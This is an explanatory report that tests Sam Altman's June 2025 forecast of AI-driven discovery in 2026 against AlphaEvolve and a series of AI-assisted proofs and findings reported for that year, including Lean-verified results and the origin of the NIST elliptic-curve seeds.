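# Sam Altman's June 2025 prediction that AI agents would start to discover new knowledge in 2026

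## What exactly did Altman predict, and what would count as its coming true?

On 2 June 2025 Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, predicted that in 2026 AI agents would begin to help people discover new knowledge or to solve hard business problems. An agent is an AI system that works towards a goal it is given over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a program that runs code, without a person directing each step. New knowledge means a result that nobody had before and that others can check, such as a proof, a measurement or a recovered historical fact.

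Altman made the prediction in San Francisco at Snowflake Summit, the customer conference of the data storage and analysis company Snowflake. Snowflake's *Session Catalog* lists a "CEO fireside conversation" between Altman and Snowflake's chief executive, Sridhar Ramaswamy, as part of the opening keynote. Sarah Guo, founder of the venture capital firm Conviction, moderated. Altman was on stage for about 15 minutes, according to TechRadar's *Snowflake Summit 2025* (2025).

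Both chief executives had something to sell, since OpenAI charges businesses for its models and Snowflake offers those models inside its own product. Constellation Research's *OpenAI's enterprise business surging, says Altman* reported that OpenAI had 3 million paying business users at the time, up from 2 million in February. Altman advised executives who were wondering when to start with AI to "just do it". He was speaking to a hall of possible buyers and had good reason to overstate what next year's product would do, so the caution of his central sentence is a little surprising.

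### The sentence and its hedges

Evans (2025) transcribed the talk at length in *Slow-Walking AI Hazardous to CEO Health, Warns OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*. Altman said he "would bet" that in the following year, "in some limited cases, at least in some small ways", people would start to see agents that "can help us discover new knowledge" or can work out answers to business problems that were "kind of very non-trivial".

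"Would bet" commits Altman to thinking the outcome more likely than not, but he gave no odds, so he could have meant 60% or 95%. "Limited cases" restricts where the discoveries happen, and "small ways" restricts how much each one amounts to. A handful of modest results would therefore be enough, provided an agent made a real contribution to each. The prediction would be false only if nearly all of 2026 passed without any such result.

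"Help us" implies that people make the discoveries and agents assist. The phrase applies only to the half of the prediction about knowledge. In the business half, agents "can figure out solutions" themselves, so a literal reading requires more independence from agents in business than in science. Altman was speaking off the cuff and probably meant nothing by the difference. The "or" matters more, because either half is enough to win the bet.

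He made a bolder claim in the same conversation. He said a company with a hugely important problem would be able to apply a great deal of computing power to it, and the following year's models would work out "things that teams of people on their own just can't do". This claim has the same deadline as the bet but none of its hedges, so it seems fair to judge it separately, as a second and much riskier forecast about business. He also imagined a chip company asking for a better chip than it could otherwise have had, and a biotech company asking for help with a disease. He said those were "not so far away", which is too vague to score.

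Altman said the AI scientist, an agent that can go and find new science, would arrive "at some point". He gave no year for its arrival, which he called a significant moment for the world. Later in Evans's transcript, he said a system would pass any test he could imagine for artificial general intelligence (AGI, usually understood as AI that matches people across most kinds of work) if it could discover new science autonomously or if it roughly quadrupled the world's rate of discovery. He treated the autonomous scientist as a separate and more distant development, so it can hardly be what he expected to arrive in "small ways" within nineteen months.

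Altman described companies' use of AI as something already happening. A year earlier, he said, he would have told a big firm that it could experiment a little, but that the technology was perhaps not "totally ready for production use in most cases". Now large companies used OpenAI's models "for a lot of stuff", and they told him this was because the models had become much more reliable. He had also heard of people whose job was to assign tasks to a group of agents, check the quality, fit the pieces together and give feedback, much as they would with "still relatively junior employees". He added that this was "not evenly distributed yet". All of this is one seller's report of conversations with customers. OpenAI's count of paying users supports what he said about growing sales, but it doesn't measure how deeply companies had worked the models into their operations.

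### How "help us discover" became "drive scientific discovery"

The best-known version of the forecast is stronger than what Altman said. BigDATAwire's *AI Agents To Drive Scientific Discovery Within a Year, Altman Predicts* (2025), published the next day, quotes him in full in its second paragraph, hedges included. But the headline changes "help us" to "drive", omits the qualifications about limited cases and small ways, and in effect merges his bet about 2026 with his prediction of an AI scientist, for which he gave no date.

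The weak reading takes the forecast as worded, which is that agents help people find something new in a few cases. On the strong reading, AI makes discoveries by itself or drives science as a whole. Events in 2026 could easily satisfy the weak reading but not the strong one, and much of any disagreement over whether Altman was right is likely to come from people judging him by different readings.

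Reports also differed on the deadline. "Within a year" of 2 June 2025 ends in June 2026, but a picture caption in the same BigDATAwire article has "within a couple of years", and TechRadar put agents that discover new knowledge "one or two years away". Both may have combined the bet with Altman's remark that the models of the next year or two would be "quite breathtaking". But "next year", said in June 2025, ordinarily means the calendar year 2026. Later that month, Altman wrote in *The Gentle Singularity*, an essay on his blog, that 2026 "will likely see the arrival of systems that can figure out novel insights". So the window runs from 1 January to 31 December 2026.

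### Later versions of the forecast

The essay differs from the bet in wording as well as date. It uses "likely" instead of "would bet", which expresses about the same confidence. It also omits the qualifiers about limited cases and small ways, and instead of helping us, the systems figure out the insights. A reader who knew only the essay would take the prediction to be closer to the strong reading, although a novel insight may still be very small.

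In *AI progress and recommendations* (2025), published on 6 November, OpenAI again hedged about size, expecting AI in 2026 "to be capable of making very small discoveries". For 2028 and beyond, it was "pretty confident" of systems that could make more significant ones, though it said it could be wrong. The forecast counts discoveries that AI makes "either autonomously, or by making people more effective". This version of the prediction is the most useful to check because it would be wrong if AI did either less or more than expected. If agents contributed to significant discoveries in 2026, as that year's proofs suggest, OpenAI's forecast was too cautious by about two years.

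In August 2026, Altman told *TIME* that he expected Astra, OpenAI's next large model, to be the first that "actually invents new things in a way that matters" (eWeek, *OpenAI’s Reset*, 2026). So he did not think that earlier models had invented anything that mattered. That is compatible with the weak reading, which does not require the discoveries to matter much. On 29 September, Constantin's *‘We now have an AI research intern’* (2026) reported Altman's announcement that OpenAI had reached its goal of an AI research intern. At the Snowflake conference he had compared the models of 2025 to office interns, so he was still describing AI as an intern, but now one that did research. An intern is still some way short of the AI scientist, for which he had given no date.

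In December, at re:Invent, the conference of Amazon's cloud business, Altman said OpenAI's next class of models would help push the frontiers of human knowledge and discover new science, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'* (2026). A longer Chinese account by 杨 (2026), *奥特曼：下一代 AI 模型或将是人类接触过的“最聪明的事物”*, adds his forecast that in 2027 people would realise they could make remarkable scientific discoveries if they had good ideas and some skill in working with AI. A few days later, on a podcast of the investment firm a16z, Altman said even the current generation of models was clearly able to make entirely new discoveries. He said the next generation, given enormous computing power and a supply of data to learn from, would invent things nobody could have invented before. 凤凰网's *奥特曼：我们正处在奇点前夜，下一代AI将发明过去无法发明的东西* (2026) carried the conversation in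 translation.

Between August and December, Altman's claims about what current models could do grew, but he still expected the really impressive discoveries to come from the next model. These remarks show what he thinks his forecast meant. They are weak evidence that it came true, since he was promoting an upcoming product each time.

### Had it already happened?

Nineteen days before the talk, Google's AI laboratory announced a system that already seems to satisfy Altman's prediction. If it does, what he predicted for 2026 had already happened when he spoke.

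The system, AlphaEvolve, grew out of an earlier one called FunSearch. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, December 2023) describes FunSearch, which suits problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to score. A researcher writes a short program that scores candidate solutions and a crude starting program that produces them. FunSearch puts two of the better programs found so far into a prompt, and a language model writes a new version. The scorer runs the new program, and FunSearch discards it if it fails and otherwise stores it with its score for later rounds. The researchers repeated this on the order of a million times.

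They tried it on cap sets. A cap set is a collection of points in n dimensions in which no three lie on a line. Each coordinate is 0, 1 or 2, and arithmetic wraps around after 2. Mathematicians want to know how large a cap set can get. In eight dimensions FunSearch found one with 512 points, larger than any known before. It also found a program that raised the proven lower bound on the long-run growth rate, C = sup cₙ^(1/n), from 2.2180 to 2.2184, where cₙ is the size of the largest cap set in n dimensions. The program then helped the researchers discover more, in the literal sense of "help us discover", because they noticed a symmetry when they read it and used that symmetry to improve the result further. Romera-Paredes and colleagues called the outcome a scientific discovery, by which they meant "a new piece of verifiable knowledge about a notorious scientific problem".

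AlphaEvolve uses the same loop as FunSearch, but on a larger scale in nearly every respect. FunSearch rewrote one function of 10 to 20 lines, whereas AlphaEvolve can rewrite files of several hundred lines, run a single test for hours, and needs only thousands of samples from the language model instead of millions. In *AlphaEvolve*, Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) have a person define what counts as better and leave the system to work out how to get there. Two of Google's Gemini models propose edits to the code, a faster one that produces many suggestions and a stronger one that occasionally produces a better one. When the researchers switched off the evolutionary part and kept giving the models the same starting program, results got clearly worse, so the gains do not come from the language models alone.

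Their most publicised result is about multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two 2×2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of the obvious 8. Applied twice, his method multiplies 4×4 matrices with 7 × 7 = 49. AlphaEvolve found a method with 48 that works for complex numbers, the first improvement in that setting in 56 years. Methods with fewer than 49 already existed, but only one of them could be applied repeatedly to larger matrices, and it worked only in a special arithmetic with two numbers. In all, AlphaEvolve beat the best known method for 14 combinations of matrix sizes.

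Novikov and colleagues also ran AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known construction in about 75% and beat it in about 20%. Some of the improvements were tiny. It raised the record for the "kissing number" in 11 dimensions, the number of equal spheres that can touch a central one without overlapping, from 592 to 593. On a problem of Paul Erdős about overlapping sets, it improved a bound in the sixth decimal place.

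AlphaEvolve also provides a precedent for the business half of the prediction. Google's data centres must assign computing jobs to machines, and a machine that runs out of memory while its processors sit idle wastes capacity. AlphaEvolve wrote a short scoring rule for these assignments. Google tested the rule in simulation, introduced it across its data centres, and measured an average recovery of 0.7% of the company's computing resources. The rule had been in use for over a year when Google DeepMind published its announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), on 14 May. Another AlphaEvolve program sped up a core calculation in the training of Gemini by 23%, which cut the total training time by 1%. A third contribution, a simplified circuit for an AI chip, is less impressive because Google's standard design tools independently found the same simplification at a later stage.

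Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, published a sceptical review, *Some comments on AlphaEvolve* (Davis, 2025), on the day of Altman's talk. He was impressed by the range of problems, the savings at Google and the drop from millions of samples to thousands, but he doubted that the mathematics mattered much. The 48-multiplication method needs complex numbers even when the matrices hold ordinary ones, and one complex multiplication takes three ordinary ones, so the true count for ordinary matrices is between 50 and 144. The proven upper limit for the kissing number in 11 dimensions is 868, and one extra sphere closes 0.36% of the gap. Davis, who stresses that he is not a mathematician, found the two papers that had reached 592 by other methods more interesting than the extra sphere. These are good objections to the importance of the results but not to their novelty, and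 Altman had predicted that agents would discover new knowledge in small ways.

Davis's complaint that AlphaEvolve "is in no sense an agent" is more relevant to the bet. He defines an agent as something that acts on the world, such as a robot or even a thermostat. AlphaEvolve only just qualifies under the definition used here, because it has a goal in the form of a score, runs code to test its attempts, and goes through thousands of steps without human direction. But it follows a fixed loop and never reads a paper or changes its plan on its own. Altman was talking about systems that an employee could give a task in plain words, and AlphaEvolve in 2025 was far from that.

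It is hard to establish how much of the work AlphaEvolve did. DeepMind wrote that its researchers could set up most of the mathematical experiments in a matter of hours, but the mathematicians Javier Gómez-Serrano and Terence Tao had suggested most of the problems on which it succeeded and advised on how to pose them. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a later study of experts using the system, describes them spending many months finding the hidden constraints and the scoring rules that would steer it to valid solutions. Both accounts can be true, because experts may need months to learn which experiment to run even if they can set it up in hours. Davis had asked DeepMind to publish the human hours, the number of attempts and the computing cost, and without those figures nobody outside the company could settle the question.

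Outsiders can check the mathematical results, but they have only Google's report for the 0.7% saving. Novikov and colleagues put the new constructions in a public notebook, where anyone can multiply out the matrices or measure the distances between the spheres. Outsiders couldn't use the system itself at first, according to Scientific American's *New Google AI Chatbot Tackles Complex Math and Science*, though the article also quotes an outside researcher who called the paper "quite spectacular". Within months others had built their own versions. One of them, *CodeEvolve* (2025), has openly available code and matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on 5 of 9 benchmark problems, which is decent evidence that the method works outside Google.

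The objection mostly succeeds. On the weak reading, something very like the predicted event had happened by May 2025, and arguably by December 2023, so Altman's date for when we would "start to see" it was too late.

It was not yet clear how far this would spread. AlphaEvolve needs an automatic score for every attempt. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), a follow-up on its mathematical uses, notes that the user typically has to provide the scorer, and Novikov and colleagues acknowledge that the requirement excludes anything involving manual experiments. That rules out most of biology and chemistry. It also rules out most proofs, because there is no score that rises as an argument gets closer to complete. Google is also not a typical business, since it has its own models, engineers and data centres. A forecast worth making in June 2025 was that general-purpose agents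 would get past these limits in 2026 when used by people who had not built them. Altman's words do not quite amount to that forecast.

### Four tests

A case counts as evidence for the prediction only if the result is new and has been checked, the agent did enough of the work, and the date fits. Novelty is hard to judge because a language model may repeat an answer from an obscure paper it was trained on without anyone noticing. Romera-Paredes and colleagues pointed out that a result can't have come from the training data if it beats the best known one on a much-studied open problem. When there is no earlier result to beat, someone has to search the literature for the answer.

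How others can check a result differs by field. In mathematics, the strictest check is Lean, a program that verifies every step of a proof written as code. In laboratory science, a second group repeats the measurement. Business results seldom get either kind of check, so a company's statement about its own savings should count for less than a proof anyone can run.

Whether a discovery meets the weak or the strong reading of the prediction depends on how much of the work the agent did. The weak reading requires only that the agent supplied a step the people involved did not have, as FunSearch did with its symmetry. Tidying the prose of a finished paper would not count. The strong reading requires the agent to have found the approach and carried it through, and a strict judge might also require it to have chosen the problem.

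The date is the simplest of the four criteria, though some results published in 2026 came from work that began earlier. The relevant date is when the agent made its contribution, so AlphaEvolve's 2025 results do not count, however well they meet the other three criteria.

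## Did AI find new mathematics in 2026?

AI found a great deal of new mathematics in 2026, including proofs of some of the most famous open problems. Claims of this kind need checking, as OpenAI learned in October 2025. Kevin Weil, then a vice-president there, announced on social media that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven others. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left behind more than a thousand problems, and the mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps a public list of them. Bloom marks a problem as open if he doesn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had instead found published papers that already contained the answers. Bloom called the announcement a dramatic misrepresentation, and Weil deleted it.

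The searches produced no new mathematics, but they were useful because old papers often describe the same problem in different words. In January 2026, users of GPT-5.2 and Aristotle, Harmonic's system for writing proofs in Lean, solved Erdős problem 728, which asks when one product of factorials divides another. Terence Tao wrote at the time that AI had solved it more or less autonomously. People who searched the literature found similar results with similar proofs, but not this result.

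Much bigger results followed in the second half of the year.

| Date in 2026 | Result | Who produced it |
|---|---|---|
| January | Erdős problem 728 | Users of GPT-5.2 and Aristotle |
| August | At least 67.2% of the zeros of the zeta function lie on the critical line (previously 41.6%) | An unreleased Claude model at Anthropic |
| 8 September | The Navier–Stokes equations can break down under a smooth external force | An internal OpenAI model |
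| 26 October | Quantum Yang–Mills theory exists in four dimensions | OpenAI |
| 26 October | The Exponential Time Hypothesis is false | OpenAI, and separately Anthropic |
| Early November | The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture is true | Physical Superintelligence, with an Anthropic model |
| 20 November | The Riemann hypothesis is true | Levent Alpöge with Claude |
| 20 November | The Navier–Stokes equations can break down without an external force | Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, with AI |
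| 24 November | Linear programming has a strongly polynomial algorithm, and the polynomial Hirsch conjecture is false | OpenAI |

OpenAI had forecast "very small discoveries" for the year, and most of these results are not small. In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (2026), Sophie Huiberts, who works on optimisation, described the results of 24 November as settling the field's two big open problems. Linear programming means finding the best value of a quantity such as profit when all the limits on it are simple sums. The new algorithm does this efficiently, in a number of arithmetic steps that doesn't depend on how many digits the numbers have. The Hirsch conjecture held that a short path of edges joins any two corners of a high-dimensional polyhedron.

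Physical Superintelligence, a startup, obtained a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture using a research system built on a model it had not developed itself. The system found the proof on the third day of a run, according to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026). The theorem limits how much less data a quantum computer can read than a classical one when answering yes-or-no questions about most random inputs. Scott Aaronson, who helped formulate the conjecture, reported in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that human experts had gone through the proof and understood it.

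### What Lean checks

Nearly all of these results came with a proof in Lean, which Leonardo de Moura created in 2013, according to the Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops it. A small program called the kernel checks each step of the proof against fixed logical rules. If the kernel accepts the proof, the theorem follows from the axioms, no matter how the proof was found, as Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. The kernel doesn't check whether the code states the intended theorem. A wrong definition can lead to a valid proof of a different theorem, so someone who knows both Lean and the subject has to read the definitions. People also have to work out what the proof means, because the check shows that the theorem is true but not why.

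In *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, Loeffler and Stoll (2025) describe writing a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis for Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. They wrote it before anyone had a proof, so nobody could adjust the statement or its definitions to suit one.

Until recently, putting a proof into Lean took people a great deal of work. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes a workshop whose participants spent five eight-hour days on the remaining pieces of the prime number theorem. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took 17 hours to put the company's Navier–Stokes proof into Lean. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), a blog post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, says that researchers had begun using Lean to timestamp their claims to theorems before writing them up in a form others could follow.

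### Two results with little human help

A 3-SAT problem is a list of conditions on n true-or-false variables. A typical condition is "x is true, or y is false, or z is true", and the task is to decide whether some choice of values satisfies every condition. Trying every choice takes about 2ⁿ steps, and better algorithms had reduced this to roughly 1.31ⁿ. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that such improvements have a limit, meaning that for some constant δ > 0, every algorithm needs at least 2^(δn) steps on the hardest cases.

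Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes the exponential time hypothesis, which says that for some constant δ > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables needs at least 2^(δn) steps in the worst case. The o(n) in the title stands for a quantity that becomes negligible compared with n as n grows, such as √n, so the algorithm eventually beats 2^(δn) for every such δ. It may still be far too slow to use, and P versus NP, the question of whether problems of this kind have fast algorithms, remains open. But computer scientists had used the hypothesis to argue that many other problems are hard, and those arguments now rest on a false assumption.

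Computer scientists had made the problem famous long before, so in that sense people chose it. But according to Anthropic, an internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm on 16 October with no human input, ten days before OpenAI released its own refutation. Anthropic's claim of no human input covers the core algorithm, but not everything in the finished paper. The result's correctness doesn't depend on that claim, because OpenAI's refutation came with a Lean proof, and researchers posted simpler proofs within days, as Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). If Anthropic's account is accurate, this is about as close as any result of the year comes to a discovery by AI alone.

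Anthropic documented its August result on the zeta function more fully. For numbers s with real part above 1, the zeta function is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + ..., and mathematicians extend it to the rest of the complex plane. The points where it equals zero determine how the prime numbers are distributed. The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is that all the zeros, apart from some well-understood "trivial" ones, have real part ½ and so lie on a vertical line called the critical line. Mathematicians had proved this for at least 41.6% of the nontrivial zeros.

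Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the whole hypothesis. According to Anthropic, the model tried 650 ideas and none worked. Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself, while Sumner contributed little beyond encouragement. It failed to prove the hypothesis but raised the proven share of zeros on the line to 67.2%. It combined recent papers by Aryan and by Baluyot, Goldston, Suriajaya and Turnage-Butterbaugh with a 2000 paper by Bombieri. The argument uses a quadratic form, an algebraic expression to which zeros on the line contribute positive directions and zeros off it contribute negative ones. It then uses an inequality to derive a minimum share of zeros on the line from averages that number theorists can compute.

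Claude downloaded 54 papers and checked whether they already contained its result, a step OpenAI's staff had skipped with the Erdős problems. Two Anthropic mathematicians studied the proof, two outside experts, Brian Conrey and Dan Goldston, examined the paper, and another Anthropic employee worked with Claude to formalize the proof in Lean. The proof depended on ideas from people, but no person had seen how to combine them. Sumner had asked for something else, so the model came close to choosing its own problem.

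### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for each of seven Millennium Prize problems, one of which asks whether a three-dimensional flow that starts smooth can reach infinite speed at some point. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that an internal system had proved it can.

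The method came from a programme that the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had pursued for several years. Tao (2026) sketches it in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium*. The equation has the form N(u) = f, where u is the flow and f is an external force. The method starts with a gentle flow that solves the equation and adds a correction that varies much more rapidly in space. The new flow needs a slightly different force. If the correction to the flow is fairly large and the correction to the force is tiny, the step can be repeated at ever higher frequencies. In the limit, the flow breaks down while the force stays smooth.

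On 7 September, the night before OpenAI's announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released results from the same programme. With extensive help from AI, they had produced breakdowns for three simpler sets of equations, including the Euler equations for a frictionless fluid. Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that they had worked for almost a year and made their breakthrough on 15 August.

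Willison also quotes OpenAI's version of events. On 1 September its staff heard rumours that two Millennium problems had been solved, and they set agents to work on all the open ones. The agents had a Navier–Stokes proof on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first one started. Kanchwala reported in *OpenAI Claims 'Internal AI Model' Just Cracked A $1 Million Math Mystery* that OpenAI said there were roughly 10,000 agents.

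Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had heard about the pair's progress and then adopted their method. He had also asked whether OpenAI had trained the model on drafts the two had put into Codex, its coding tool. He wrote that OpenAI said the model did not look up user data, but didn't answer the question about training. Howlett reports in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* that Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, denied any influence, telling reporters, "We did not use their prompt or models or proof." If OpenAI's dates are right, its agents finished two days before Buckmaster and Alpöge published, so they can't have used the published papers. But the rumours alone probably helped, because they suggested that the problem was within reach. On either account, the basic strategy came from Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, and the agents completed it.

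Lean confirmed the proof, but many experts thought OpenAI had proved the wrong theorem. The Clay Institute's official statement of the problem allows an external force, and OpenAI's proof needs a very contrived one. Most specialists wanted to know whether a fluid can break down without one. In Howlett's *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, Luis Silvestre of the University of Chicago said, "The most important problem is unsolved." By then, three mathematicians had proved that OpenAI's method cannot work without the force.

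The version without an external force remained unsolved for about two months. On 20 November, Alpöge and Buckmaster released a proof of it, again using AI heavily and again in Lean. Tao (2026) writes in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that they took a different route that experts had expected might work. They computed an approximate solution that repeats itself at smaller and smaller scales, then proved that an exact solution lies close to it. The two mathematicians chose the version of the problem that mattered to the field, which OpenAI's 10,000 agents had not done.

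### The Riemann hypothesis

On the same day, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis as a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean, with no paper. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that a week earlier, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus had expected a proof around 2035, and in July they had expected one in the 2040s. He adds that many of the forecasters don't keep their forecasts up to date.

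The proof is based on a method Sergei Stepanov used on a related problem about curves over finite number systems. Stepanov built a polynomial that vanishes many times over at each point he wanted to count. A polynomial has a limited number of zeros, counted with repetition, so there can't be many such points. Whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to this repeated vanishing. Maier reports that the decisive idea, which Alpöge credits to Claude, was to imitate it with a long chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. For a sum over primes up to X, the chain has about √X links.

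Alpöge chose the problem and the general approach. In the note, which Mowshowitz quotes, he says he was trying to combine two ideas that worked together in a toy case, and that he guided the search to the right full-sized version. Claude then "far outpaced me near the finish line", he wrote. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, concludes that current AI could not have done it alone. Nobody has tested that, but Alpöge's account supports Marcus's main point that an expert steered the work for months. Alpöge also credits Claude with the step that mattered most. Altman's phrase "help us discover" describes this collaboration well, though the discovery is much bigger than the "small ways" he predicted.

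A day after the proof of the Riemann hypothesis was released, the Lean and Mathlib communities declared "full confidence" in it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two independent tools had confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, and several checkers written in different programming languages had accepted the proof. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, separately checked all 175,187 files and found that the main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms. Those theorems also cover the generalised hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that govern primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15. The Clay Institute still lists the problem as unsolved because its rules require formal publication and at least two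 years of scrutiny, as 澎湃科技's *AI攻克黎曼猜想”获Lean数学社区认证* (2026) explains.

### Is a proof that nobody understands knowledge?

Alpöge acknowledged that nobody could explain the proof from end to end when he released it. A prose version he drafted with Claude ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he decided not to publish it. The best argument that this falls short of mathematical knowledge comes from a declaration issued ten weeks before the proof, on 11 September, by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the most prestigious prize in mathematics. Tao (2026) posted the declaration on his blog in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*.

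The signatories accepted that AI could now solve major open problems, but objected that solving problems is only a proxy for the real aim of understanding. 第一财经's *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (2026) sets out their argument. A famous problem is valuable because solving it has usually required a new idea that others then simplify, teach and reuse, sometimes over centuries. Companies that treat such problems as a benchmark can quickly produce true-or-false answers without producing these ideas. Hasty announcements leave no time to extract what is new or to cite earlier work. The signatories also worried about students, who learn to do research by working on problems.

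Some of OpenAI's output fits that description. On 6 October it released 372 results in 719 documents. Huiberts (2026), in *This is normal bad work*, complained of missing attribution, serious errors and proofs that were extremely hard to follow, and called the documents "exhaust fumes" from an internal benchmarking effort. But at least one idea from OpenAI's October work was good enough for someone else to build on within weeks. The timeline in Alpöge's note begins with an OpenAI result announced on 6 October, a determinant related to Stepanov's method.

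Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied to the medallists in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). He agreed that understanding is what matters but argued that the standard for it has always changed. Mathematicians accept the classification of finite simple groups, although its proof fills thousands of pages that no one person can fully absorb. The comparison with AI is imperfect, since people wrote those pages and understood the parts they wrote. In *The Future of Mathematics*, Avigad (2026) found mathematicians online more positive than outsiders expected, although they all recognised that their daily work would change.

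A theorem can also be useful before anyone understands its proof. Thousands of published results assume the Riemann hypothesis, and mathematicians can now drop that assumption. They may also understand the proof sooner than one would expect from its 17 million lines. Five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, rewrote it in about 76,000 lines, and Rubinstein confirmed that it still passed. Rubinstein's 265-page guide for human readers leaves much to do, because it reduces the hypothesis to thirteen statements without proving them.

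The medallists' objection doesn't affect the weak reading of Altman's forecast, because the Riemann proof is new and others have checked it, whether or not anyone understands it yet. But the objection counts against the claim that AI drove mathematics as a whole in 2026, because people still had to turn many of the answers into ideas that others could use.

### Who deserves the credit?

OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof led to a different complaint. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), a committee of five outside experts accepted the proof but said OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work it rests on. Yang–Mills theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, and physicists had used it for decades without a proof that its quantum version is mathematically well defined. OpenAI proved this for four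 dimensions, which is half of another Millennium Prize problem. The other half, the "mass gap", was still open in late November.

Poor citation matters because readers who don't know about the earlier work will overestimate what the AI did. For Navier–Stokes, they would credit OpenAI's agents with a strategy that Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had spent years developing. Poor citation doesn't make a proof wrong, and mathematicians have always built on one another's work. But companies can give credit, as Anthropic did in August when its announcement named the papers Claude had used.

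The credit disputes therefore weaken the strong reading but not the weak one. Huiberts goes further and argues that experts would soon have found results like those of 6 October even without AI. That is plausible for many of the 372, and perhaps for Navier–Stokes, where people were already close, but much less plausible for the Riemann hypothesis.

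## Did AI discover anything new outside mathematics?

AI did discover new things outside mathematics in 2026, but the best-confirmed discoveries came from old records, and the evidence for discoveries about nature is weaker. Part of the reason is that claims about nature are harder to check. A computer can check a proof in hours, but a claim about a cell needs an experiment, which may take months and can fail for reasons unrelated to the claim. A claim that a drug helps patients needs trials that last years. Zitnik (2026) makes this comparison in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*. He adds that laboratories have confirmed several findings by AI systems, but that the full loop from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis is "still often anecdotal".

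### The elliptic-curve seeds

Many secure systems rely on digital signatures that use elliptic curves, which are equations of the form y² = x³ + ax + b. In 2000 the US standards agency NIST adopted a set of curves together with "seeds" that the National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied. A seed is an arbitrary 160-bit number. Anyone can put it through a scrambling function called SHA-1 and derive b from the output, which shows that nobody picked b directly. But the NSA never explained where the seeds came from, and some people suspected that it had tried seeds until one produced a curve with a weakness only it knew about.

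Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) recounts that the best available story about the origin of the NIST elliptic curve seeds came from Jerry Solinas, a longtime NSA employee, who remembered scrambling a joke along the lines of "Give Bob and Jerry a raise". Nobody found the sentence, even after the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda announced a bounty in 2023. According to Faridi (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds*, someone at Anthropic gave the question to an unreleased research model in October 2026 without mentioning Solinas's story. The model found the answer, which did not involve a joke, in under half an hour.

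*The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (Valsorda, 2026) explains how the NSA generated the seeds. Its program took the time from the computer's clock, as a number of seconds, and used it to start drand48, an ordinary random number generator. Every 20 bytes of output formed a candidate seed. If the resulting curve failed the standard's requirements, the program tried the next 20 bytes. For P-256, one of the five main curves, the clock read 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997, and the 1,842nd candidate was the published seed.

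Valsorda checked this by writing a separate program, which reproduced ten published seeds. A coincidence is practically impossible. Two years contain about 2²⁶ seconds, and a few thousand candidates from each starting time bring the total to roughly 2³⁹, so a wrong method would have about one chance in 2¹²¹ of producing any particular 160-bit seed. The method also yields eleven valid seeds that NIST never published. The reason is unknown, but Valsorda suggests that a bug in the original software may have rejected them.

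The discovery makes a backdoor much less plausible. Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange had described a way to steer towards a weak curve, but it required 70 bits of freedom, or 2⁷⁰ seeds to choose from. Valsorda calculates that the NSA would have had barely 30 bits, even if it had been free to pick any second in 1997–98 and any of the first 16 suitable candidates. Specialists had not been seriously worried about a backdoor, and Anthropic called the result "a fun closing chapter".

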